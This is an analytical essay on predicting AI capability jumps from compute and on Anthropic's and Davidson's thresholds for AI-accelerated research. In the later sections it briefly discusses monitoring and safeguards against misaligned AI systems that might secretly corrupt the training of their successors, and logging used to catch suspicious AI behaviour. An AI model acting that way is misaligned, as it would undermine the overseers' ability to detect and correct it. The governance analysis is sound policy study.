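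OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 57% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4 on the same problems. The comparison favors GPT-4 because its training data included some of the benchmark's practice problems. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of human test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th.

Other scores hardly changed. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination or on two school-level English exams. In competitive programming it stayed below the 5th percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard coding exercises, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. No one could have predicted from the increase in compute alone which exams GPT-4 would pass.

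Time horizons give a more general comparison. GPT-3's was nine seconds. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's was 36 times as long, or a few minutes, and that this gain fitted the longer trend. The conversion taken from Ho and colleagues predicts that a 1,500-fold rise in effective compute would lengthen the horizon about 90 times. It overestimated the gain by a factor of two to three, which is acceptable for a rough guide but too large an error for setting a safety limit.

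Training compute became a worse guide to progress after GPT-4. GPT-5 used around a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. That is only about five times GPT-4's training compute, but GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5, released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's low-precision estimate. A regulator who tracked only training compute would have classed GPT-5 as a small step.

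### What OpenAI could forecast

A developer that can forecast the next model's abilities has less to fear from a large step. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. A run of that size was too large for extensive tuning by trial and error, so the company had designed training methods that behaved predictably at different scales. It then trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

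L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's loss, C is training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The small runs used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the smallest used about as much as GPT-2. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately.

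Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. For this it used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems. It falls smoothly as compute grows, but a smooth fall can mean an abrupt change in the pass rate. Suppose a model solves every problem in a group 1% of the time, which makes the left side 4.6. If further compute halves that number three times, the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, and then to 56%.

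OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was a real achievement, and it shows that prediction across a thousandfold gap in compute is sometimes possible. However, the method works only for problems that every smaller model can solve at least once, given enough attempts, because otherwise there is no curve to extend. The abilities that a safety team most wants to foresee, such as planning a complex cyberattack, are probably ones that small models lack entirely.

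OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Forecasts of this kind also assume that the training method stays the same. An outside forecaster who had tried to predict GPT-4 from the behaviour of earlier models wrote in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* that the biggest weakness of his approach was that it neglected new algorithms, such as those that let GPT-4 take images as input. A developer with a new algorithm can repeat the small runs and fit a new curve, but small runs may not reveal the algorithm's benefit if most of it appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

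### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. If they were right, even a modest increase in compute could produce unwelcome abilities that nobody expected.

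Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, a test might give a model credit for a sum with a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will give a fully correct answer about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The score seems to leap even though the skill improves steadily, and a researcher who gave credit for each digit would have seen the improvement coming.

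Later work found that better scoring does not fully solve the forecasting problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%. It will choose that answer if the most probable wrong answer has 19%, but not if it has 22%. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore has to know how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers will change with scale.

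The dispute is therefore partly settled. Some abilities appear suddenly only because of how they are scored, and a developer who measures partial progress will get more warning of them. But many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing in practice, so the threat to victims can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If an attack on a computer network requires 20 successful steps, an AI system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 95% per step, it will complete about 36%.

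### Running a smaller trial first

After GPT-3 came out, some people concerned with AI safety argued online about whether a developer might skip the intermediate sizes. One participant imagined a new design that looks unremarkable in small experiments but improves faster than its rivals as it grows. OpenAI might then give it 100 or even 10,000 times the usual compute just to see what happened. Researchers might not carry over any safety fixes they had made one by one to the old design, or those fixes might not work in the new one.

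One participant replied that a 10,000-fold increase would be unprecedented, and that a sensible developer would try a 100-fold increase first. This trial would add only 1% to the compute needed for the full run. The participant did not regard the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as an important discontinuity, even ignoring the models trained in between. On this view, jumps of that size were possible but rare, and were no reason to give up on finding and fixing problems as they arose.

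The 1% figure is right, but it buys only a limited kind of safety. After the trial, the developer still faces an untested step of 100x, enough to lengthen the time horizon about 17 times by the conversion from Ho and colleagues. A closer trial costs more. If the final step is to be no larger than *g*, the last trial costs 1/*g* of the full run:

| Final untested step | Cost of the last trial |
|---|---|
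| 100x | 1% |
| 10x | 10% |
| 4x | 25% |

For a company with competitors, the time this takes may matter more than the compute. Epoch AI mentions speculation that GPT-4's training took about 100 days, and on the same chips a trial with a hundredth of the compute would take about one day. Testing the resulting model properly could take weeks. A company under pressure is more likely to cut the testing than the trial run, since the trial also protects its investment.

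The participant who proposed the trial also argued that leading developers already spend so much on training that nobody could suddenly spend 10,000 times more. Epoch AI's later projections support this. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thinks will probably become feasible by 2030, but only if developers invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the expansion. So in 2023 no company could have taken such a step by buying chips. This limit doesn't apply to better algorithms, because a developer can use them on chips it already has.

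The exchange ended without agreement on what happens when a trial goes badly. The worried participant asked what a company would do if an alarm went off partway through scaling up. The other expected the company to switch the system off and look for a fix, because by then people would remember earlier AI failures that had cost companies a great deal of money. That seems plausible if those failures were public and expensive, but less so if the earlier systems were too weak to do serious damage.

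### GPT-2 and the "discontinuous world"

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it withheld the full model and the source code, citing the risk of malicious use, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and then the full model some months after that. Many academic researchers thought the concern was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

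In early 2025 OpenAI gave its own account of that caution in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. In such a world, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example.

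OpenAI came to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, a developer learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching how people use it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history. As Nolan reports, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was effectively iterative deployment. He said many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, none of which was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried more that if a company describes past caution as a mistake, people who want to delay a future release may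 have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage has the stronger argument about GPT-2. A staged release makes sense whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, because it has little downside and lets a developer change course. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show it was wrong to check. OpenAI is more convincing in its general claim that lessons from one model help with the next, and it could cite its own record as support. In an earlier statement about AGI, OpenAI described the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models better aligned and easier to steer.

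How useful those lessons are depends on how different the next model is. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed essay published by MIRI, objects to the word "continuous". In forecasting, the word means only that progress stays on trend, not that it is slow or safe. OpenAI's post predicts that AGI will begin to transform the world within a few years, and that the transformed world will differ more from today's than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. Being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable. The essay argues that a company can't expect centuries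 of change in a few years and also reassure people that the transition will be gradual.

The criticism applies more to OpenAI's 2025 post than to its earlier statement. There, OpenAI already placed AGI on a continuum, but also warned that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It said that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase compute.

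### Why the rise did no great harm

The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is weaker evidence for the safety of small steps than it first appears. Suppose OpenAI had made the whole 10,000-fold increase in one run in 2019. The system would still have had a time horizon of a few minutes, made up facts and failed at hard programming. It might have caused more trouble than GPT-4 did, since OpenAI would have had no experience of training models on human feedback at scale or of how millions of people try to misuse a chatbot. But it could not have taken over anything. The weakness of the systems may have protected people more than the size of the steps did, and that protection shrinks as the starting systems become more capable.

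OpenAI also learned from intermediate systems, both through small training runs and through public use. Such systems will be less useful if a new method behaves differently at scale, or if developers test for the wrong things. In 2026, for example, while using a long-running model internally, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed.

The time between releases was partly a matter of luck. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and in that time other companies published models of intermediate size and the public got used to ChatGPT. No rule required OpenAI to wait, and its pace depended on how quickly it could obtain chips and improve its methods. A company with plenty of chips and AI systems doing much of its research could achieve the same increase in effective compute in far less time.

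## Anthropic's thousandfold threshold of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic named a pace of AI progress that it would treat as a danger sign: a thousandfold yearly rise in effective compute. The figure appears in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0 of a voluntary policy (the RSP) first published in September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. One threshold, which Anthropic replaced in 2026, concerned AI that can do AI research and included the thousandfold figure.

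### How Anthropic arrived at a thousand

A model would reach this threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined such an acceleration as two years of progress in one year, relative to the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, and a projected rise counted as well as an observed one.

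To turn this definition into a number, Anthropic multiplied three yearly gains:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The first is the growth in compute used to train leading models, the second is the gain from better algorithms for language models, and the third is the gain from post-training. Growth of 35x a year for two years gives 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The rounding makes little difference, since a thousandfold rise still takes 1.9 years at that pace.

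The third factor, 3x for post-training, has the least support. Anthropic called it an informal estimate, but cited research by Epoch AI for the other two. The table shows how the results change if the true figure is different. The last column gives the speed-up over the average pace needed to reach exactly 1,000x in a year.

| Yearly gain from post-training | Average yearly scaleup | Two years' progress | Speed-up that gives 1,000x |
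|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12x | about 140x | 2.8 times |
| 2x | 24x | about 550x | 2.2 times |
| 3x (Anthropic's estimate) | 35x | about 1,200x | 1.9 times |
| 4x | 47x | about 2,200x | 1.8 times |

Raising the informal factor from 2x to 4x quadruples the result, because the calculation squares it. This sensitivity matters little if Anthropic applies the definition directly, since progress can double in speed whatever its earlier speed was. It matters more if people treat 1,000x as a fixed limit, but even then the speed-up needed to reach the limit only ranges from 1.8x to 2.2x.

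Leaving out post-training altogether makes a larger difference. Two years' progress is then about 140x, and progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was faster, at roughly 170x a year from training compute and algorithms alone. Other companies released models between those two, so the world's best model probably improved more slowly. Still, no AI system was doing AI research in 2020. A burst of spending on chips can apparently speed up progress almost as much as the acceleration Anthropic meant as a sign of automated research, and the 2024 definition applied whatever the cause.

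More chips alone are unlikely to raise effective compute a thousandfold in a year, now that the largest training runs are so expensive. If algorithms and post-training improved at their usual pace, training compute would have to grow about 146-fold in a year instead of 4.2-fold. Software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms, data and post-training on the same hardware, is the more plausible route. If compute keeps growing 4.2x a year, software has to contribute about 290x instead of the usual 8.4x. On a logarithmic scale that is 2.7 times the normal pace, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a commentary on the new policy. AI systems would therefore have to much more than double the pace of software progress to double the overall pace.

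### Problems of measurement

Stein-Perlman raised several other concerns about the thousandfold figure, though he called them small. One is that researchers have to infer effective compute from noisy benchmark scores. An assessor would call for emergency measures after estimating a rise of 1,000x, but would report a year of fast progress after estimating 100x.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric. It could run such tests on its own models during training, but the threshold concerned the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor that kept its training methods secret.

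Stein-Perlman is also concerned about delay, because by the time anyone has observed a thousandfold rise over the past year, the current pace will be faster still. Suppose progress starts the year at the old rate of 35x a year and speeds up steadily until the year's total reaches 1,225x. Progress has then averaged twice its old speed, so by the end of December it must be running at three times the old speed. If it stayed there, effective compute would grow about 43,000-fold in the following year. Anthropic included projected rises to help with this, but their accuracy depends on the forecasting method.

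He also suspected that 3x was too high for post-training, and that ordinary progress might soon fall below 35x a year. If it fell to 20x, progress would have to be about 2.3 times as fast to reach a thousandfold increase in a year. A fixed threshold would then allow a larger acceleration than Anthropic had intended.

Anthropic planned to avoid these problems for a while by using an easier test. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would conclude that it couldn't automate or dramatically speed up AI research either. This test is sensible for weak models, but the best systems now complete some AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so it can no longer show that they lack this ability.

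### A yearly pace made up of smaller steps

The threshold describes a yearly rate of progress, not the step from one model to the next. A developer that released nothing for two years and then produced a model with a thousand times the effective compute of its predecessor would have averaged 32x a year. That is slightly below the old pace, so the model would not meet the threshold, even though the thousandfold step was untested.

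Anthropic dealt with step size in a separate rule, which called for a comprehensive assessment whenever a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way. Staff would set out the most likely ways people could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and test whether it had the skills to help them. They would run these tests on versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the model and remove its safeguards. They would also forecast how much the model might improve before the next assessment. Anthropic wanted to finish each assessment within about a month.

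If effective compute grew a thousandfold in a year, it would go through about five fourfold increases (4^5 = 1,024), which would call for about five assessments, or one every 2.4 months. At the old pace of 35x a year, there would be two or three, or one every 4.7 months. A month of testing would take up about 40% of the time between assessments at the faster pace, compared with about 20% at the old one.

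Anthropic's 2023 policy required an assessment every three months as well as after every fourfold rise in effective compute. The 2024 version extended the three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often rather than thoroughly. If effective compute rose a thousandfold in a year, the fourfold rule could require assessments even more often than every three months.

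The estimate of five assessments a year is also too high. The fourfold rule applied only to gains in the pretrained model, whereas the 35x figure includes post-training. Without post-training, effective compute grows about 12x a year at the old pace, or fewer than two fourfold steps. If progress were twice as fast, there would be three or four steps a year.

Faster progress from post-training alone would not trigger the fourfold rule more often. Anthropic had no metric for such gains, so it planned a new assessment once six months' worth of them had accumulated. If effective compute rose a thousandfold in a year, six months of progress at that rate would be about 32x. The largest untested step could then be 32x rather than 4x, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, ordered an earlier assessment. This gap has become more important since 2024 because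 developers now rely more heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining.

The six-month limit was somewhat loose. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, so a model could pass the six-month mark before anyone checked. He thought six months was acceptable in 2024, but expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to dangerous and progress was faster.

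### The safeguards that Anthropic attached

Anthropic set the threshold mainly because it thought automated AI research could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". This is the adaptation-lag concern applied to the company's own testing. Anthropic also thought that automated AI research might be an early warning of automation in other research fields.

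The safeguards changed over the next few months. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, split the threshold in two. The company called the ability to replace an entry-level researcher "AI R&D-4" and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration "AI R&D-5". The thousandfold figure now applied only to AI R&D-5.

| Ability | October 2024 | March 2025 |
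|---|---|---|
| Replace an entry-level researcher | At least ASL-3 security, with stronger security expected | ASL-3 security |
| Cause dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-3 security, with stronger security expected | At least ASL-4 security |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. Both security standards in the table protect a model's weights, the numerical values someone would need to steal to run a copy of it. ASL-3 protects against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not against a government programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. ASL-4 would protect against attackers with the resources of a state, and the company thought AI R&D-5 might require even stronger security.

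In 2024 Anthropic expected that dramatic acceleration would call for protection against states, and in 2025 it made this protection the minimum. But it dropped its expectation that a model able to replace its junior researchers would call for the same protection.

Anthropic also expected to write an "affirmative case" at either level, identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. The case could draw on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and on measures such as monitoring. It is useful because secure storage does not stop a misaligned model that the company itself is running.

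Neither version attached a deployment standard, Anthropic's term for rules on how people use a model, to AI R&D-4 or AI R&D-5. Yet the company had defined deployment to include use by its own employees, and a developer would have strong reason to use a model internally if it sped up AI research. The affirmative case might have addressed such use, but Anthropic left its contents largely open.

If Anthropic could not meet a required standard, it promised interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible too, it would restrict the model further. For ASL-3 security, this could mean deleting the model's weights and pausing the training of any model at least as capable. However, Anthropic might lower its standards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own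 systems, and press the US government to regulate. This exception would likely apply in a year of dramatic acceleration across the industry, so the strictest requirements might have lapsed when they were most needed.

### Was the bar too high?

Many critics thought the thresholds for AI research came too late. Under the 2023 policy, a model would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards by succeeding at more than half of a set of autonomous tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 Anthropic made that result a checkpoint that prompted further testing and faster preparation. A member of SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk, complained that the new policy was weaker than the old one. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post agreed that the threshold for AI research was now "much higher". Anthropic said it made the change because models at the earlier level would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

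The threshold's height mattered because weaker security would remain in force almost until models reached it. Even if AI progress became one and a half times as fast, so that effective compute grew about 200-fold in a year, the 2025 policy would not require protection against theft by states. A model could replace all of Anthropic's junior researchers and still need only ASL-3 security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued in May, narrowed that standard further by excluding sophisticated insiders as well as insiders working for a state.

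Anthropic justified leaving targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 by arguing that the models concerned would not add much to a state's ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a model that helps amateurs with weapons, since a government may already have its own weapons experts. It is much less convincing for a model that can do AI research, because a government that stole one could use it to build better systems, whatever expertise it already had.

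Some alignment researchers argued that AI companies would need protection against the most capable state attackers once AI made their research several times more productive. The pace of progress might not have doubled by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments still take time and chips, and growth in training compute depends on money and factories as well as ideas. A model could therefore become very attractive to thieves well before it caused a thousandfold rise in effective compute in a single year. Other critics wanted a lower threshold partly so that Anthropic could practise applying its stricter rules before it had a large workforce of automated researchers.

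The best argument for a high bar is that safeguards against states are extremely burdensome. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why he led Anthropic's later rewrite of the policy. He reports that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching AI R&D-5, or a similarly demanding threshold for weapons, within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, it might have to restrict its models to a few tightly controlled settings. With a lower bar, Anthropic would have faced this choice even sooner.

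Karnofsky thinks a safety rule should reduce risk as much as possible for the burden it puts on the business. If a rule is very burdensome and brings little benefit, staff may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and safety specialists may spend their time on compliance instead of more important work. Such a rule can also turn people against safety measures in general. A company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors.

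He has some evidence that a cautious policy can impose safeguards long before anyone can show they are necessary. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The burden of those protections was bearable, and Karnofsky believes they made the company's models much harder to misuse. A pause lasting years would be far harder to defend on equally uncertain evidence.

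Karnofsky's argument supports setting a high bar for a pause, but it also strengthens the critics' case for preparing early. If protection against states takes years to build, a threshold that takes effect after the pace of progress has doubled comes too late. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was supposed to give Anthropic time to prepare ASL-3 security, but ASL-4 had no similar checkpoint. According to Karnofsky, preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3 because the goals seemed daunting and abstract. The company could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

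*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the prospect of expensive safeguards or a pause gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare its higher thresholds reached. The 2024 policy left that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Honest estimates of effective compute can differ by a factor of ten, so a company that would prefer to stay below 1,000x may well find a defensible method that gives a lower figure.

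## Thresholds on the speed of progress: Davidson's tripling and Anthropic's doubling

Disputes over how to estimate effective compute matter less if a threshold is a multiple of the usual pace of progress, because a method that overstates every year's progress by the same proportion will still show correctly whether the pace has doubled. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposed such a threshold in March 2025. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its thousandfold figure and kept only the multiple. Davidson's example works out at 8x a year and Anthropic's at 81x, but the accelerations are similar.

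### Davidson's danger line

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) considers AI very dangerous once it could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2023. In his example, the compute a developer needs to reach a given performance halves every 12 months. At triple speed it halves every four months, so after a year the developer needs an eighth as much. With the same chips, its effective compute has risen eightfold.

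An eightfold rise is much smaller than the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson compares it to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any extra training compute, a change the world coped with well enough. He finds it far more frightening here because it would start from more capable AI. He estimates that tripling the pace would probably take AI that can do more than three-quarters of AI research tasks, and such a system may already be close to surpassing human experts at hacking, persuasion and strategy. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, an eightfold rise lengthens the time horizon about 3.6 times, so a system that can do a day's work unaided could then do tasks that take three or four days.

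The figure covers only better training algorithms. Davidson expects prompting, fine-tuning, running costs and the software that lets a model use tools to improve three times as fast too. He also thinks that soon after anyone observes a tripling, progress may be considerably faster still.

He worries about software in particular because growth in chips is slowed by the need to wait for new generations and raise the money to buy them. Developers can also estimate how many chips a rival owns, and so rule out that it is racing ahead. If progress comes from algorithms, a developer can fear that a rival has a secret lead and have no good way to check, so both may cut corners.

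### How much warning a doubling gives

Davidson wants developers to pause before they reach the danger line, unless they already have strong protections. His main warning sign is software progress at double the 2020–23 pace, with three years' worth achieved within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. He chose a period this long so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's progress in six months. He wants developers to measure their progress every two months.

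How much notice this gives depends on how quickly progress speeds up. The table shows how long before the tripling each version of the test would be met if progress sped up steadily from its normal pace to three times that pace.

| Time taken to go from normal to triple speed | Notice from the 18-month test | Notice from the six-month test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15 months | 21 months |
| 2 years | 3 months | 9 months |
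| 18 months | none | 6 months |
| 1 year | about 3 months too late | 3 months |

The 18-month test is therefore useful only if the acceleration is gradual. The six-month test does better, but it is more likely to give a wrong result by chance, and a developer would have to be confident about the cause before using it. The figures also assume perfect measurement, so developers would get less notice in practice.

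Davidson knows that this warning sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he proposes another that doesn't depend on speed. Developers would test whether a new model can do a set of AI research tasks by itself. For instance, they might argue that a model unable to do five out of ten such tasks could not greatly speed up their research. The test needn't measure the speed-up, but it must be very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace. If a model passes and the developer doubts that it is dangerous, Davidson would have the company pause, give a few employees access, and run a randomised trial of how much the model helps them. If the company then went ahead, it would review the decision every month for six months.

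He would also want at least a temporary pause if software progress doubled in speed for a reason other than AI, while the developer worked out the cause and whether the faster pace would last. This fits the concern about adaptation lag, since a speedup leaves safeguards just as far behind whether or not AI caused it.

### Protections and speed limits

A developer could continue past the warning sign if it had the right protections, of which Davidson prioritises three. The developer's security would have to withstand both a well-resourced state and its own best AI systems. Its alignment measures, restrictions on what its AI can do, and monitoring would together have to keep a misaligned system from secretly corrupting the training of its successors. A responsible outside organisation would have to approve the developer's most important decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities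 rapidly.

He gives somewhat lower priority to a speed limit. The developer would work out how fast it could improve its AI while staying safe, given its current staff and procedures, and promise not to go faster. Faster progress means it must test more often and get outside approval more quickly. It also leaves less time to explore what a new model can do, and less time for whistleblowers to speak up if managers ignore the rules. Rivals would have less reason to rush if they could see that the developer had committed to a limit.

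Davidson does not give a number for the limit, but the lag model used earlier shows how a developer might choose one. If a developer is willing to let its newest system have four times the effective compute that its safeguards are ready for, and they take a year to catch up, it can increase effective compute 4x a year. If they take six months, it can increase it 16x a year, and if they take three months, 256x. So a speed limit also gives a developer a reason to make its safeguards catch up sooner, provided that it is honest about how long they take.

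A developer could get out of the promise by exceeding the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", or by publishing a new policy with a higher limit. The word "demonstrably" is important because most companies probably think they are more careful than their rivals. Even so, the limit offers rivals little reassurance unless an outsider has to approve any increase. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei has since gone further and called for laws that control the pace of AI development.

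### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

When Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it left out effective compute, including the thousandfold figure in its 2024 definition. It kept the rest of that definition, so the threshold still applied to a model that Anthropic judged could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was now part of a broader threshold for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic would test only for AI research at first.

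Readers pointed out that the wording could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, also gave two ways to meet the threshold. One is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automated research also has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Anthropic said publicly that the changes did not significantly affect the policy's substance, but in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

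Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the acceleration test harder to meet. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". This wording was still in force in mid-November 2026.

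The July change affects cases where AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of chips would have slowed progress from 9x a year to 3x, but AI tools keep it at 9x. Under version 3.1 that would be a doubling, because one year brings the 9x that would otherwise have taken two. It isn't one under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that in such a case the pace might only stay level.

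That is reasonable if the concern is adaptation lag, since a steady pace leaves no less time for safeguards than before. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, with the loss of human oversight that Chan and colleagues warn about. Under the July wording, this is not acceleration, so only the separate test of whether models could replace the whole research staff might apply.

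Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate can also raise the threshold a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of capability progress about doubled in April 2024. By their conversion, the older pace equals roughly 8x effective compute a year and the newer one roughly 61x. Doubling the older pace would require about 65x a year, and doubling the newer one about 3,700x. These are loose estimates for the whole field rather than for Anthropic, but they suggest that the choice of baseline can matter more than whether the threshold is a doubling or a tripling.

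Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at the threshold. Its 2025 policy required the company to have security against states before continuing with a model at this level. According to GovAI, Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. The goals include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished one of them, an automated method of finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

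Anthropic now recommends security against the strongest states for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow that recommendation alone. It promises to delay development only if it clearly leads its competitors or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Davidson would have a developer pause until its protections are in place, though he too allows an exception to his speed limit for competitive reasons.

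### Putting 8x, 81x and 1,000x on one scale

Anthropic illustrates its doubling by supposing that compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9x. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81x. Anthropic does not claim that 9x is the real pace.

AI that does research can quickly speed up software progress, but it can't easily speed up the building of chip factories. If compute still grows threefold, software has to supply the other 27x. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three times the normal pace of software progress. Doubling the overall pace therefore means tripling the pace of software progress, which is Davidson's threshold for danger.

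The general rule is

overall speed-up = 1 + w × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the speed-up in software progress and *w* is the share of normal progress that comes from software, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the 9x example, *w* is 0.5. In Anthropic's 2024 calculation, *w* is about 0.6, because compute contributed 4.2x a year and software 8.4x. Davidson gives no figure for chips, so the table uses Heim and Koessler's estimate of 4x growth a year.

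| Threshold | Normal yearly growth (chips × software) | Growth at the threshold (chips × software) | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's warning sign | 4 × 2 = 8x | 4 × 4 = 16x | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Davidson's danger line | 4 × 2 = 8x | 4 × 8 = 32x | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's 2026 example | 3 × 3 = 9x | 3 × 27 = 81x | 3 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic's 2024 threshold | 4.2 × 8.4 = 35x | 4.2 × 290 = about 1,225x | 2.7 times | 2 times |

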